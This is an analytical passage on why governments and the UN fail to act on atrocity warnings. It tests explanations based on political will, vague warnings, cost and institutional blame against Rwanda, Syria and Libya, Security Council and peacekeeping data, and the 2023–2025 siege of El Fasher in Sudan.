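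At the UN, prevention also means interfering in the affairs of the governments that employ the staff. One staff member compared it to a colonoscopy, "both intrusive and embarrassing". Call and Campbell think high salaries, generous benefits and very little internal accountability encourage officials to avoid quarrels with member states. An official with a comfortable job risks far more by annoying a government than by staying quiet.

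Regional organisations have many of the same problems, but Call and Campbell find that they sometimes act much earlier. The African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS led preventive efforts in Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia, and the UN added support later. When protests forced out the president of Burkina Faso in 2014, officials from both organisations and a UN envoy flew in the next day and helped to start talks, so large bureaucracies can sometimes move fast. Regional bodies need fewer members to agree, which fits the institution account, but their members also have more to fear from a war next door. The comparison can't show which matters more.

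### When blame makes officials do too much

Fear of blame can also lead officials to act rather than wait. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed the airspace over northern Europe, following long-standing guidance to avoid ash clouds however thin they were. Within three days, the number of flights had fallen by more than 80 percent. The closure disrupted travel for 10 million passengers and cost the industry over 1.7 billion dollars. After five days, the authorities began letting aircraft fly where the ash was thin. A regulator who lets a plane crash will face far more blame than one who strands passengers, so grounding everything was the safe choice for the regulator, whether or not it was best for everyone else.

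The institution account should therefore be about which mistake officials expect to be punished for, not about bureaucracies being naturally timid. If we swap the blame for a false alarm with the blame for missing an atrocity in the table, the official's average blame is 3.2 for the raid and 1.6 for waiting. Waiting still brings less blame because false alarms are so common. If missing an atrocity got the official fired and a false alarm drew only a sarcastic remark, the official might approve raids on very thin evidence.

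Nobody knows whether governments under-react to foreign threats more often than they over-react. Most research on surprise attacks and missed warnings starts from disasters, so researchers keep finding officials who were too slow, and they naturally recommend more warnings and a greater readiness to act on them. But the same caution that kept governments from stopping a genocide may also have kept them out of several foolish operations, which historians won't study because they never happened. To compare the two mistakes, researchers would have to count needless interventions as well as missed atrocities.

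Over-reactions also show that officials can be wrong without fearing for their jobs. People tend to apply the lesson of the last vivid success or failure to cases that only look similar. The 1999 intervention in Kosovo persuaded British leaders that force could change a regime and that a good result would win over the doubters, which encouraged them to invade Iraq in 2003. Somalia may have led UN officials to make the opposite mistake. If Riza sincerely believed that a raid in Kigali would end like the raids in Mogadishu, he overestimated the danger, and the cost account explains the refusal better than the institution account.

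### Separating the institution from indifference

Explaining inaction by institutional pressures can be as circular as explaining it by a lack of will, if the only evidence that officials feared blame is that they did nothing. Before looking at the decision in question, an investigator should find out what happened to people who acted and failed, and to people who waited and were wrong. Promotions, dismissals and earlier inquiries are useful evidence. So are private letters and diaries, because an official who argued for action in private and for delay at work was probably responding to the pressures of the job. Barnett's recollections suggest this did not happen at the UN, since he and his colleagues believed what they were recommending.

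A better test is whether officials act differently after the rules or the likely blame change, especially if the same people stay in their posts. The UN was enthusiastic about peacekeeping in the early 1990s but became cautious within a few years, after Somalia. Its staff probably had not stopped caring about foreigners. In a smaller example, the Framework Team became less able to act as more agencies joined. Neither case is conclusive. After Somalia, officials had new information about the dangers as well as a new fear of blame, and the evidence for the Framework Team's decline is a general description, not a count of its decisions.

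Fear of blame doesn't fully explain the American decision to bomb Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. Power says it was the first time in the twentieth century that anyone had made it politically damaging to do nothing about genocide. But Bob Dole, besides embarrassing the President, won a veto-proof vote in Congress to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia's Muslims. Lifting the embargo would have led European peacekeepers to leave, and American troops would have had to go in to get them out, so waiting had become dangerous as well as embarrassing.

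Officials in the State Department's European bureau believed that their superiors wanted to hear from them, and they protested about Bosnia through official channels. The department's Africa staff kept their warnings about Rwanda to themselves. According to Power, they were just as outraged but did not think their outrage was relevant. The institution account explains their silence quite well, but it doesn't explain why their superiors were so uninterested in Rwanda. For that we may need the will account after all. Both accounts can be true of the same failure, the institution account of the desk officers and the will account of the superiors whose priorities they had learned to anticipate.

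Leaders can change what their officials get blamed for, so an organisation that stays timid for years may be timid because its leaders prefer it that way. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that the United States and other permanent members of the Security Council were pressing the peacekeeping department every day to avoid another Somalia. Riza denied that he was trying not to irritate the Americans, but governments that demand caution daily can't reasonably blame the bureaucracy for its caution. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of Barnett's book and two others, concludes that the UN was responsible for failing to stop the genocide, and that the books also harshly criticise the leaders of the most powerful states.

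To argue that leaders lacked political will, a critic must show that they knew their officials had reason to keep quiet, had a practical way to change that, and rejected it because they preferred the silence. Member states have turned down several chances to improve the UN's warnings. In 2000 a panel on peace operations proposed a new office to analyse conflicts for the Secretariat. Campbell and Meier report that governments quickly blocked the proposal because they feared that the few countries with the best intelligence services would control the office. Governments that rejected it for this reason put their sovereignty ahead of better warnings. They lacked will in the loose sense, but many were weak states afraid of strong ones, and their objection doesn't show that they were indifferent to massacres.

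Campbell and Meier suggest a list of minimum actions for the UN to take when a conflict is about to escalate, modelled on the checklists that relief agencies already use for emergencies. The list would create a deadline, and officials could point to it if the alarm turned out to be false. Introducing it would also be a good experiment. If the same officials then acted earlier, fear of blame was probably what had held them back. If nothing changed, lack of political will would look like a stronger explanation.

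## Comparing cases to tell the explanations apart

All four accounts can explain why UN headquarters refused the weapons raid in Kigali in January 1994. The informant's story was hard to check, the raid looked dangerous, officials expected blame if peacekeepers died, and powerful governments had little interest in a stronger force. Without one of these obstacles, headquarters might have approved the raid, or the other three might still have led it to refuse. An investigator can't tell which from this case alone, and so has to look for cases in which one obstacle was missing.

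### What studies of failure leave out

Studying only the warnings that governments ignored cannot show whether public attention makes governments act. Suppose a researcher studies 60 ignored warnings and finds that the public was paying no attention in 45 of them, or 75 percent. If the same governments acted on 40 other warnings, and the public was paying no attention in 30 of those, the share is also 75 percent, which suggests attention made no difference. If the public was paying no attention in only 10 of the 40, attention would look important.

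Studying only failures also over-represents hard cases. Suppose governments act on 20 warnings, half about killings that are easy to prevent and half about ones that are hard to prevent. They succeed in nine of the easy cases and one of the hard ones. A historian who studies only the ten atrocities that still happened, nine of them hard to prevent, may decide that prevention never works, when it worked half the time. *Being Present Where It Counts* (Hultman and Corsant-Colat, 2025), a study of UN peacekeeping, notes the same problem in its own data, since there is nothing to observe when a mission prevents an attack.

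Studying only successes has the same flaw. Martin Binder notes in *Paths to intervention* (2015) that early research on the UN mostly looked at crises where the UN had intervened and ignored those where it hadn't.

Researchers who include cases of inaction have to decide which ones count. Whidden's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Peace Enforcement* (2025), lists at least 223 cases since the start of 2006 in which a government or armed group killed more than 100 civilians. The Security Council authorised sanctions or force in eight of them, less than 4 percent. Whidden then excludes cases where coercion was practically impossible, because the killers' state was a permanent member of the Council or a nuclear power, or because the crisis never reached the Council's agenda. That leaves 94 cases of inaction and raises the Council's rate of action to about 8 percent.

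Setting aside nuclear powers makes sense, since nobody was going to send troops to fight Russia. Setting aside crises that never reached the agenda is riskier, because governments can keep them off it, as China did in Whidden's own examples of Xinjiang and North Korea. *Where do Peacekeepers go?* (Kroeker 2023) cites a finding that fewer than 30 percent of civil conflicts between 1990 and 2016 reached the Council's formal agenda. If some stayed off because powerful states did not want to act, a study that starts from the agenda will leave out the cases in which reluctance mattered most.

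### What each account predicts

A good comparison looks for a change that should affect behaviour under one account but not under the others.

| What changes | Will account | Vagueness account | Cost account | Institution account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings become clearer | Little change | Much more action | Little change | Little change |
| A cheap option that would work appears | Little change, unless it is almost free | Little change | Much more action | Little change if it could still go wrong in public |
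| Officials get less blame for false alarms and more for missed atrocities | Little change | Little change | Little change | Much more action, even from the same officials |
| The state's own interests in the country grow | More action | Little change | More action | More action if superiors start asking for warnings |
| The public pays more attention | More action | Little change | Little change | More action if the public blames people who wait |

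The most useful changes to look for are clearer warnings, options that require less sacrifice, and new rules for assigning blame, because each should matter a great deal under only one account. A change that gives leaders more to gain from stopping a war is less useful, because the will account and the cost account predict the same effect. A leader who expects to gain needs less concern for the victims to act, and the gain also offsets the sacrifices.

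Campaigners have sometimes relied on this prediction anyway. Hiebert (2016) describes two reports on preventing genocide, one from the Will to Intervene project and one from a task force led by the former American cabinet members Madeleine Albright and William Cohen. Both rejected moral appeals as ineffective and presented genocide as a threat to national security. If governments had responded, that would have shown that self-interest moves them, but not how much they had cared about the victims beforehand.

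The predictions also assume that only one obstacle is blocking action. If a warning is vague and no workable plan exists, clarifying the warning will change nothing, even though its vagueness was a real problem. So if action follows a change, that is decent evidence for the matching explanation, but continued inaction is only weak evidence against it.

### An attempt to measure political will

Mark Whitlock's 2024 thesis, which ranks political will from token to interventionist, is the fullest attempt to treat it as a measurable cause. Only members of his university can read the whole thesis, but he explained it in an interview that the Geneva Graduate Institute published. Whitlock had worked on conflict warning systems, and colleagues kept telling him that the systems worked fairly well but outside governments lacked the will to respond. He wanted to find out whether they were right.

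His four levels of will combine attention, which is roughly how much notice leaders take of a crisis, with valence, a psychologists' term for how positive or negative a feeling is. Separating out attention is useful because a president who has barely noticed a massacre may behave the same way as one who has studied it and decided to stay out. The scale for responses has five levels, and stronger responses require a government to spend more money and eventually to risk its soldiers' lives.

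Whitlock then compared how the United States responded to atrocities in Libya and Syria, using John Stuart Mill's method of concomitant variation. Mill reasoned that if one thing regularly rises and falls with another, the two are probably causally connected. Whitlock concluded that differences in will among the most senior decision-makers explain much of the difference in what states did.

The conclusion depends on whether he measured will separately from action. If a government counts as having "interventionist" will because it intervened, the two scores are bound to match, and the explanation is circular again. The interview does not cover how he scored will. A study could rule this out by having one group of people rate leaders' will from records made before the decision and another group rate the response.

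Even if he scored will fairly, Libya and Syria differed in many ways at once. Whidden traces what happened at the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Libya on 26 February 2011 and authorised force on 17 March, after a request from the League of Arab States. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had quarrelled with most Arab leaders, and none of the permanent members protected him. In Syria, the Gulf states and then the League condemned the government's violence from August but did not ask for outside intervention. On 4 October Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would only have threatened sanctions.

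The vagueness account explains this contrast poorly. By October a UN official had told the Council that more than 2,000 people had died in Syria, and the UN's human rights chief, Navi Pillay, had reported that the government's attacks might amount to crimes against humanity. The Council had clear information about Syria but did much less than it had about Libya.

The difficulty of intervening better explains the different responses to Libya and Syria. Syria had stronger air defences, and much of the violence there took place in crowded cities, whereas Libya's rebels held territory that aircraft could protect. The United States would also have had fewer partners in Syria and no legal authority, because there was no Arab request and no Security Council resolution. A president who cared equally about Libyans and Syrians could therefore have bombed only Libya's government.

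A defender of the will account could reply that American leaders have got around such obstacles before. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's approval. In September 2014 the United States started bombing the Islamic State group inside Syria, also without a Council resolution, so the deadlock evidently did not stop it once American leaders saw a threat to their own country. This is good evidence that they valued American security more than Syrian lives, which few people would have doubted. It is weaker evidence that attacking the Syrian government would have been feasible, because Syrian forces mostly did not interfere with those strikes.

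Whitlock's theory treats allied support as part of how will works. In his account, governments that want to act look for like-minded partners, who make it harder for others to free-ride and reduce the political damage to leaders at home. That may be true, but partners also make an operation cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government with the same will would do more when it has them. It would help to know who approached whom. If American officials had asked Arab governments to support intervention in Syria and those governments had refused, the missing coalition would be evidence for the cost account.

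The intervention in Libya was also one reason for inaction in Syria. It went on to help overthrow Gaddafi, and when Russia vetoed the Syria resolution, its ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria "separately from the Libyan experience". India, Brazil and South Africa, which abstained, had similar worries about regime change. The two cases are therefore not independent tests of political will.

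### When the Security Council takes strong action

Comparing more countries makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one country explains the result. Binder examined the Security Council's response to 31 major humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004. Thirteen of them drew what Binder called a strong response, meaning a coercive one: sanctions, peacekeepers authorised to use force, or military intervention.

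Binder scored each crisis from 0 to 1 on five conditions: how many people were killed or displaced inside the country, how badly the crisis affected neighbouring countries, how well the state could resist intervention, how deeply international organisations were already involved, and how much the press had covered the crisis before the Council acted. Binder also scored the response, from 0 for no action to 1 for military intervention.

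The method looks for combinations of conditions that are enough to produce a strong response. A crisis's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores on the parts. Burundi, for example, scored 0.86 for suffering, 0.8 for earlier involvement and 0.64 for effects on its neighbours, so it scored 0.64 for all three together. If X is a crisis's score for the combination and Y is its score for the response, then

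consistency = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ X

where Σ means adding up all 31 crises. The result is 1 if no crisis scores higher on the combination than on the response. Burundi's response scored 0.8, so it fits. For severe suffering, earlier involvement and effects on neighbours together, consistency was 0.92. It was 0.96 when a weak target state replaced effects on neighbours. These two combinations account for 11 of the 13 strong responses. Most weak responses, 14 of 18, occurred where the state could resist, and either outsiders had been little involved or the suffering was limited and mostly stayed inside the country.

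A simpler way to read the same scores is to split the crises at 0.5 on each condition and count the strong responses on each side.

| Condition | Strong responses when it was high | Strong responses when it was low | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering inside the country | 12 of 23 | 1 of 8 | None, but it counts against complete indifference |
| Effects on neighbours | 12 of 21 | 1 of 10 | Will or cost |
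| Earlier involvement | 12 of 15 | 1 of 16 | Cost or institution |
| Power to resist | 2 of 16 | 11 of 15 | Mainly cost |
| Press attention | 3 of 4 | 10 of 27 | Will or institution, but weakly |

The target state's power to resist and earlier outside involvement most clearly separate the crises that got a strong response from those that didn't, but the two factors overlap. Ten of the 11 crises in weak states where outsiders were already involved got a strong response. None of the 12 crises in states that could resist and had seen little outside involvement got one. Only eight crises had a weak state or earlier involvement but not both. Three of those got a strong response, but eight cases are too few to tell which factor matters more.

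Power to resist fits the cost account well, because a strong army makes intervention more dangerous and less likely to work. But Binder's measure also counts powerful allies. When Russia protects a friendly government, the obstacle is Russia's own preference, and other members of the Council may be willing to act.

Earlier involvement is more ambiguous. Having troops and diplomats already in a country makes it easier to do more, but governments and officials may also fear the embarrassment of letting their own mission fail. Binder measured earlier involvement on much the same scale as the response itself, so the finding is partly that the UN does more where it has already done something. As Binder points out, earlier involvement can't explain why the UN got involved in the first place.

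The effect of suffering is easier to interpret. Under the decision rule, a leader who placed no value on foreign lives would ignore the number at risk. The Council was much more likely to act when more people were suffering, though it still took no coercive action in almost half of the severe crises. Its members may have been worried about refugees and regional wars as well as the victims, so the effects on neighbours don't clearly favour the will account over the cost account.

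Press attention had a limited effect. Sierra Leone scored 0 for press coverage and eventually got a military intervention, while the first Chechen war scored 0.7 and got only humanitarian aid. Shaming a government is unlikely to achieve much if the state responsible for the killing has nuclear weapons and a UN Security Council veto. But most crises had little coverage compared with Bosnia, so these cases are a poor test of what heavy coverage could achieve in a weaker country.

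Northern Uganda is a possible case of indifference. The suffering was severe, the effects on neighbouring countries were serious and, by Binder's measure, the government had little power to resist, yet the UN sent only humanitarian aid. The only condition for a strong response that was missing was substantial earlier involvement.

Rwanda, on the other hand, gets the highest possible score for its response. Binder scored each crisis by the strongest measure the Council took, and in June 1994, when most of the victims were already dead, the Council authorised a French-led intervention. The study therefore shows which crises eventually got a strong response, but not whether it came in time. It also leaves out shorter crises that early diplomacy might have stopped, so it provides little evidence about the kind of action that atrocity warnings are meant to produce.

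Binder did not include the permanent members' interests as a separate condition. No resolution can pass against their wishes, so the claim that their interests decide what the Council does is nearly true by definition. A better test would measure those interests in advance, for example through trade or alliances. Whidden reports that Beardsley and Schmidt did something like this for international crises between 1945 and 2002, and found that a conflict's severity and potential to escalate explained UN involvement better than the permanent members' interests did. However, they studied wars between states, and most atrocities happen within a single state.

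Whidden proposes that, since 2005, the Council has authorised sanctions or force against a government when four conditions are met: more than 1,000 people have died, UN officials have described the violence as possible atrocity crimes, a regional organisation has requested or endorsed intervention, and the government has no ally among the permanent members. Clear language therefore matters somewhat, because official descriptions help members agree on what they are facing. But the Council imposed no coercive measures on Syria, even though UN officials had described the violence there as possible atrocity crimes.

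Whidden drew the theory from the cases it explains, so it needs testing on new ones. Another of its requirements, that members agree peaceful means have failed, also nearly restates the vote it is meant to explain. If the theory is right, the threshold of 1,000 deaths is discouraging for anyone who issues warnings. The Early Warning Project uses the same number to define a mass killing, so the Council would not be ready to use coercion until a mass killing had already occurred.

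### Where peacekeepers go

The Security Council sends peacekeepers more often than it authorises outside military interventions, so researchers have more cases to compare. Hultman (2013), in *UN peace operations and protection of civilians*, examined every internal armed conflict from 1989 to 2006. The UN was more likely to send a mission where violence against civilians was high, but mainly after 1999, when the Council first gave a mission an explicit mandate to protect civilians.

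The timing matters because the rules changed: once a mandate tells peacekeepers to protect civilians, people can blame the UN for standing by, so the institution account predicts more action. Hultman similarly argues that the Council as a whole has an interest in showing that it takes such violence seriously, because its credibility depends on it. But governments may also have come to care more about civilians after Rwanda and Bosnia, and that could have produced both the new mandates and the new missions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether the same governments also did more for threatened civilians when acting outside the UN, where the new mandates did not apply.

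Other studies of where peacekeepers go have conflicting results. In Kroeker's review, four studies found that more battle deaths made a UN mission more likely, and four found no such link. Some researchers found that the UN avoids countries with large armies, but one found this only for missions without a mandate to use force, and another did not find it at all. Results on the permanent members' interests are also mixed. One study found that missions were more likely in countries that traded more with those members, while others found them less likely in those members' former colonies and near neighbours.

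Slow decisions may explain some of the confusion about whether deadly wars attract peacekeepers. The Council took more than eight years to authorise a peace operation in Burundi after putting the conflict on its agenda, but less than two months in Côte d'Ivoire. People go on dying while the Council deliberates, so a delayed mission arrives after more people have died. A researcher may then conclude that the deaths attracted the peacekeepers, when the delay helped to cause the deaths. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only deaths that occurred before the Council first discussed the conflict. Deaths do seem to affect which conflicts the Council discusses. Lundgren and Klamberg (2023), in *Selective Attention*, found that between 1989 and 2019 it was more likely to take up conflicts that killed many soldiers or civilians.

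Once a mission is in a country, its commanders still have to decide where to put their troops. Hultman and Corsant-Colat divided African countries with UN missions into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and followed each square month by month from 2012 to 2022. They found 398 times that a mission opened or reinforced a base. Missions were more likely to do this where armed groups had recently killed more civilians, but even in the worst-hit squares the estimated chance in a given month was at most about 4 percent.

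Missions also responded to killings by government forces, though less strongly. An earlier study covering 2000 to 2011 found that missions were less likely to deploy where government forces were attacking civilians. The later study also counts reinforcements to existing bases, which may explain part of the difference.

Indifference doesn't easily explain why peacekeepers respond more weakly to killings by government soldiers than to killings by rebels, since it would be odd for them to care less about the soldiers' victims. A mission needs the host government's cooperation, and confronting its army could get the peacekeepers expelled. This fits the cost account if commanders fear losing the ability to protect anyone, and the institution account if they mostly fear a dispute with headquarters. Governments may also hide their killings better than rebels do, which would favour the vagueness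 account.

The same data could provide a cleaner test, because rain makes it harder to help people without changing how much anyone cares about them. In the rainy season, roads deteriorate and peacekeepers struggle to reach remote areas, while rebels move more easily and kill more civilians. If missions respond less to similar attacks in wet months than in dry ones, the difficulty of reaching the victims probably explains the difference.

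## A worked example: El Fasher from 2023 to 2025, and El Obeid in 2026

In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured El Fasher in Darfur and killed thousands of civilians. Researchers had been warning of this for more than two years. The warnings are dated, an official watchdog has reviewed one of the British government's main decisions, and several people involved have testified to Parliament. In June 2026 similar warnings followed about another Sudanese city, El Obeid, so we can also ask whether governments behaved differently after the first warnings came true.

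### Two years of warnings

The RSF and Sudan's regular army seized power together in 2021 and went to war with each other in April 2023. Within months the RSF had killed large numbers of Masalit people in West Darfur. By November it held all of Darfur's five state capitals except El Fasher. Many Fur and Zaghawa survivors of the massacres in Darfur twenty years earlier lived in the city and the camps around it.

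The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health uses satellite images and public information to detect threats to civilians. Its director, Nathaniel Raymond, described its warnings in *Written Testimony* (Raymond 2026) to the House of Commons International Development Committee. The lab briefed British officials more than two dozen times from July 2023 onwards and published nearly 70 reports during the siege. The table gives the main dates.

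| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The lab tells Security Council members that an attack on El Fasher is likely, and asks for peacekeepers | The Council sends none |
| November 2023 | The lab concludes that an assault is imminent | The RSF burns farming villages around the city in early 2024 |
| April 2024 | The lab reports publicly that the siege has begun | In June, Security Council resolution 2736 calls for de-escalation, and the assault pauses |
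| Early 2025 | The lab tells the Foreign Secretary's staff that Zamzam, a nearby camp, is in urgent danger | The RSF burns part of the camp in February and captures it in April |
| 26 September 2025 | The lab tells a British diplomat at the UN that the city is about to fall | The RSF launches its final assault on 26 October |

Nobody knows how many people died. According to Raymond, the UN human rights office concluded that the RSF killed at least 6,000 people in the first six days, though in other accounts the UN figure covers three days. The lab estimates that as many as 60,000 people may have died in October and November. It based this on reports from people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and more than 150 piles in satellite images that looked like clusters of bodies. In *2025 Speech on Gaza and Sudan*, Champion (2025) told the Commons that an academic had given MPs 60,000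 as a low estimate for the first three weeks.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because the UN's is a minimum for a few days, while the lab's covers a longer period and relies much more on inference. Satellite images can show a pile of bodies but not how many people are in it, and the RSF spent months burning and burying corpses. One MP said that aid workers in Chad had expected 90,000 people to cross the border after the city fell, but only 45,000 arrived. Some of the missing may have died, but others may have fled elsewhere or been taken prisoner. A resident who went back a year later found the city destroyed and largely abandoned, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026).

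Raymond took part in these events, and he testified in a personal capacity rather than for Yale. He has an obvious interest in showing that his warnings were good and that others failed to use them. But he based his testimony on messages, meeting notes and phone records. Kate Ferguson, who runs the British charity Protection Approaches and was often in the same meetings, said a number of his dates matched hers. His evidence is therefore fairly strong on what the lab told officials and when, but weaker on what ministers were thinking, which he mostly had to infer.

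### Whether officials understood

The lab's warnings were much better than the Rwanda warnings on most of the criteria for grading a warning. In July 2023 the lab could already name the attackers, the likely victims and three of the camps at risk. It estimated that up to 1.5 million people were in danger and that the RSF could not approach the city before the dry season, when the roads would become passable.

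The timing was its weak point. In November 2023 the lab thought an assault was imminent, but the city held out for almost two more years. An official who remembered that could reasonably have discounted the next warning. Raymond says that in 2024 the Foreign Office told the lab to give only one warning that the city was falling, and to wait until it was sure.

Meeting that request would have made the warning more reliable but much less useful. During the pause in June 2024, tens of thousands of people escaped by truck, by donkey cart and on foot. By late September 2025 the lab was nearly certain, because it could see vehicles in position to breach the last minefield. But by then the RSF was surrounding the city with earth walls, which Amnesty International measured at 57 kilometres, according to allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026). People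 who had waited for a certain warning had very few ways out.

British officials seem to have understood the danger. Two days after the final assault, Kate Foster, the Foreign Office's Africa director, described the situation in El Fasher as "a risk that has been coming over an extended period of time" in evidence for the International Development Committee's *The situation in Sudan* (2025). The vagueness account might explain some of the hesitation in 2023, when the attack was still a forecast, but it explains very little after the spring of 2024, when the RSF was starving and shelling the city and anyone could read about it.

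### What a peacekeeping force would have needed

In July 2023 British diplomats asked Raymond what could prevent a massacre. He recommended moving a rapid reaction brigade from the UN mission in neighbouring South Sudan, because recruiting new troops would take too long. He thought the Council had four months before the roads dried out.

The brigade would have needed a new Security Council mandate and an agreement with Sudan's government. It would also have needed aircraft, field hospitals, a way to evacuate casualties, and better communications and intelligence. Raymond called the plan complex and expensive and admitted at the meeting that the Council was unlikely to approve it, but he still begged members to plan for it.

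Later events suggest he was right about the Council. In February 2024 it closed the UN's small political mission in Sudan after the warring parties stopped cooperating and Sudan withdrew its consent. That November, Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians, drafted by Britain and Sierra Leone, that all 14 other members supported. A government that expected this could care a great deal about El Fasher and still decide that lobbying for a brigade was a waste of time. The cost account therefore explains Britain's part in the lack of peacekeepers quite well, but it explains Russia's much less well, because Russia could have let the resolution through by abstaining.

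Some campaigners think governments accept these obstacles too easily. *Protecting Civilians In Sudan*, by Andemariam, Khair and Delbaere, calls the veto, the lack of Sudanese consent, the shortage of money and the absence of a peace to keep "excuses for inaction" that governments must overcome. That description fits some of the obstacles better than others. Rich governments can find money if they want to, but Britain could not remove Russia's veto, however strong its political will.

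### The options Britain turned down

Britain leads the Security Council's drafting on Sudan, so its choices mattered more than its size would suggest. In autumn 2024 its officials wrote a paper on protecting Sudanese civilians. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the official watchdog for British aid, reviewed the decision a year later. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan* lists four options:

1. Set up an international protection mechanism.
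2. Support Sudanese groups that protect their own communities.
3. Support efforts to hold armed groups to account and to negotiate with them.
4. Add more protection work to humanitarian aid.

The Foreign Office chose the fourth, which ICAI called the least ambitious. It gave the International Committee of the Red Cross an extra £10 million for activities including protection, and funded two smaller organisations that work on civilian protection and mediation.

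Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report*, a summary of a Guardian article, blamed cuts to the aid budget. The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because Britain doubled its aid for the Sudan crisis in November 2024 and announced its next big aid cut only in February 2025. ICAI's interviewees saw the value of supporting local groups but said the country team was too short-staffed to take on a complicated new programme. Liz Ditchburn, the ICAI commissioner who presented the review to MPs, said officials had also doubted whether some of the options were politically feasible.

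It was reasonable to reject an international mechanism as infeasible because Russia could block it, but that objection is weak against supporting local groups, which needed no UN vote. Andemariam and colleagues report that such groups negotiate local truces, run early-warning systems and evacuate whole neighbourhoods. With support, they might have got more people out while the roads were open, though they could not have defeated the RSF.

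The Foreign Office was short of staff for Sudan even though it employs at least 16,000 people and ministers had named Sudan as one of three priorities for humanitarian aid. A dozen more people would have been a tiny expense. Ditchburn said the department's systems made it hard to move staff, and that it had found it easier to send extra people to London jobs preparing for a conference on Sudan than to the team that ran the aid. This suggests poor management more than indifference, although ministers who cared enough could have overruled the system.

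In its reply, *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's review of UK aid to Sudan* (UK government 2025), the government "does not accept" ICAI's description of it as having taken the least ambitious approach to preventing atrocities. It points out that Britain led the creation of a UN fact-finding mission and paid £1.5 million for a project that verifies attacks on civilians. Both are worthwhile, but they mostly document killings. The prospect of a trial may deter some future commander, but it evidently did not deter the ones outside El Fasher. The government accepts that Britain's protection work could go further and mentions two new programmes, which officials were still designing two months after the city fell.

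It is unclear who made the choice. Ditchburn told MPs in October 2025 that officials had put the options to ministers. In June 2026 the minister for Africa, Jenny Chapman, told the committee she did not think ministers had ever received a set of options on Sudan and failed to choose the most ambitious. She had held the Africa post only since September 2025, and she offered to correct the record if she was wrong. Ministers are responsible for the choice if they saw all four options. But if officials removed the bolder ones first, ministers could not have chosen them, which would support the institution account.

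### Pressure on the United Arab Emirates

Raymond's main complaint is that Britain would not confront the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a much less demanding step than sending peacekeepers. He says the drones, artillery and mercenaries that made the RSF's victory possible came from the UAE, and that Britain knew this. The UAE denies backing the RSF. Gavin (2026), in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, writes that there is ample evidence that it does.

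Raymond's best evidence that pressure could work is the RSF's pause in June 2024. When the Security Council passed resolution 2736, which Britain had drafted, the lab watched RSF vehicles stop. A confidential source told the lab that the UAE had just ordered the RSF to hold its assault. Raymond thinks the attack resumed once the UAE and the RSF had decided that nobody would enforce the resolution.

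Satellite images can show that vehicles stopped but not why. The RSF might have needed to rest or resupply, and the explanation relies on one anonymous source. Still, the timing makes it plausible that a resolution that required almost nothing of those who adopted it gave tens of thousands of people time to leave. When asked whether criticising the UAE would have saved lives, Raymond said "Absolutely", but then conceded that nobody can know what would have happened.

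Chapman gave the opposing argument in evidence for the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). She said that about a dozen countries were interfering in Sudan, and that those selling drones could easily cut their links with Britain, which would then lose its ability to bring them into negotiations. She doubted that naming the UAE would have had much effect on El Fasher. When the chair asked whether Britain had put its relationship with the UAE ahead of preventing a genocide, she said she would be surprised if it were that simple.

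Her argument is about lives as well as British interests, and it depends partly on how likely Britain's influence was to produce a peace, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose naming the UAE had a 10 percent chance of preventing 20,000 deaths in El Fasher, which would save 2,000 lives on average. Suppose it also had a 50 percent chance of ending Britain's influence, and that this influence had a 2 percent chance of producing a peace that saved 100,000 people. Naming the UAE would then lose 1,000 lives on average, fewer than it saved, so Britain should have done it. If the influence had a 5 percent chance of producing peace, naming the UAE would lose 2,500 lives on average, more than it saved, and Chapman would be right to keep quiet.

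So a lot depends on what private diplomacy was achieving. By October 2025 Britain had been talking to the outside powers throughout the eighteen-month siege, and the siege had only tightened. Britain's influence probably achieved little, although a minister could reply that things might have been worse without it.

There is also evidence that Britain had other reasons for its silence. In May 2024, Raymond says, he showed Foreign Office staff data from phones that had recently been inside RSF headquarters. One had travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, at a time when no commercial flight connected the two cities. The officials asked him to publish the data. They said the UAE was threatening Britain with consequences if Britain confronted it over the RSF, though nobody told him what the threats were. Raymond concluded that the officials wanted political cover. The lab published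 evidence about weapons instead, because it would have lost a way of predicting attacks if it had revealed the phone data.

Raymond is the only source for this part of the story, but government staff gave ICAI a milder account. They said their approach to Gulf states had to take account of commercial relationships and regional security cooperation, as British diplomacy does everywhere. ICAI concluded that such considerations had constrained Britain's political stance in the region. It published this eight months before Raymond testified, and it had no warnings of its own to defend.

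In October 2025 the MP Monica Harding cited a report in The Guardian that British military equipment had been found in Sudan, and that Britain kept approving exports of the same type to the UAE after the Security Council had received evidence of this. Chapman replied that the items included vehicle engines sold in the past and diverted, and that she did not believe Britain was breaking its own rules. If The Guardian was right about the later approvals, they would be better evidence of Britain's priorities than its silence, because a government can't easily argue that it needs to sell equipment in order to keep talking.

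### What officials had to fear

Ferguson agreed with Raymond that high politics had mattered, but she had more often seen the Foreign Office respond to a looming crisis by asking for more evidence, with no consequences for officials who were indecisive. "The thing to do is to hesitate," she told the committee. She thought this culture, and the lack of any strategy for preventing atrocities, explained the choice of the least ambitious option better than high politics or a lack of resources did. She had also met resistance within the Sudan team to the whole idea of atrocity prevention.

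A general election also limited what one evidently willing minister could do. In spring 2024 Andrew Mitchell, then a Foreign Office minister, asked Ferguson and a colleague for a list of people to telephone about Sudan and what he might say. The government called the election just as they sent the list. Pre-election rules then prevented Mitchell from continuing several things he had already started, and Ferguson thought the incoming ministers were badly prepared.

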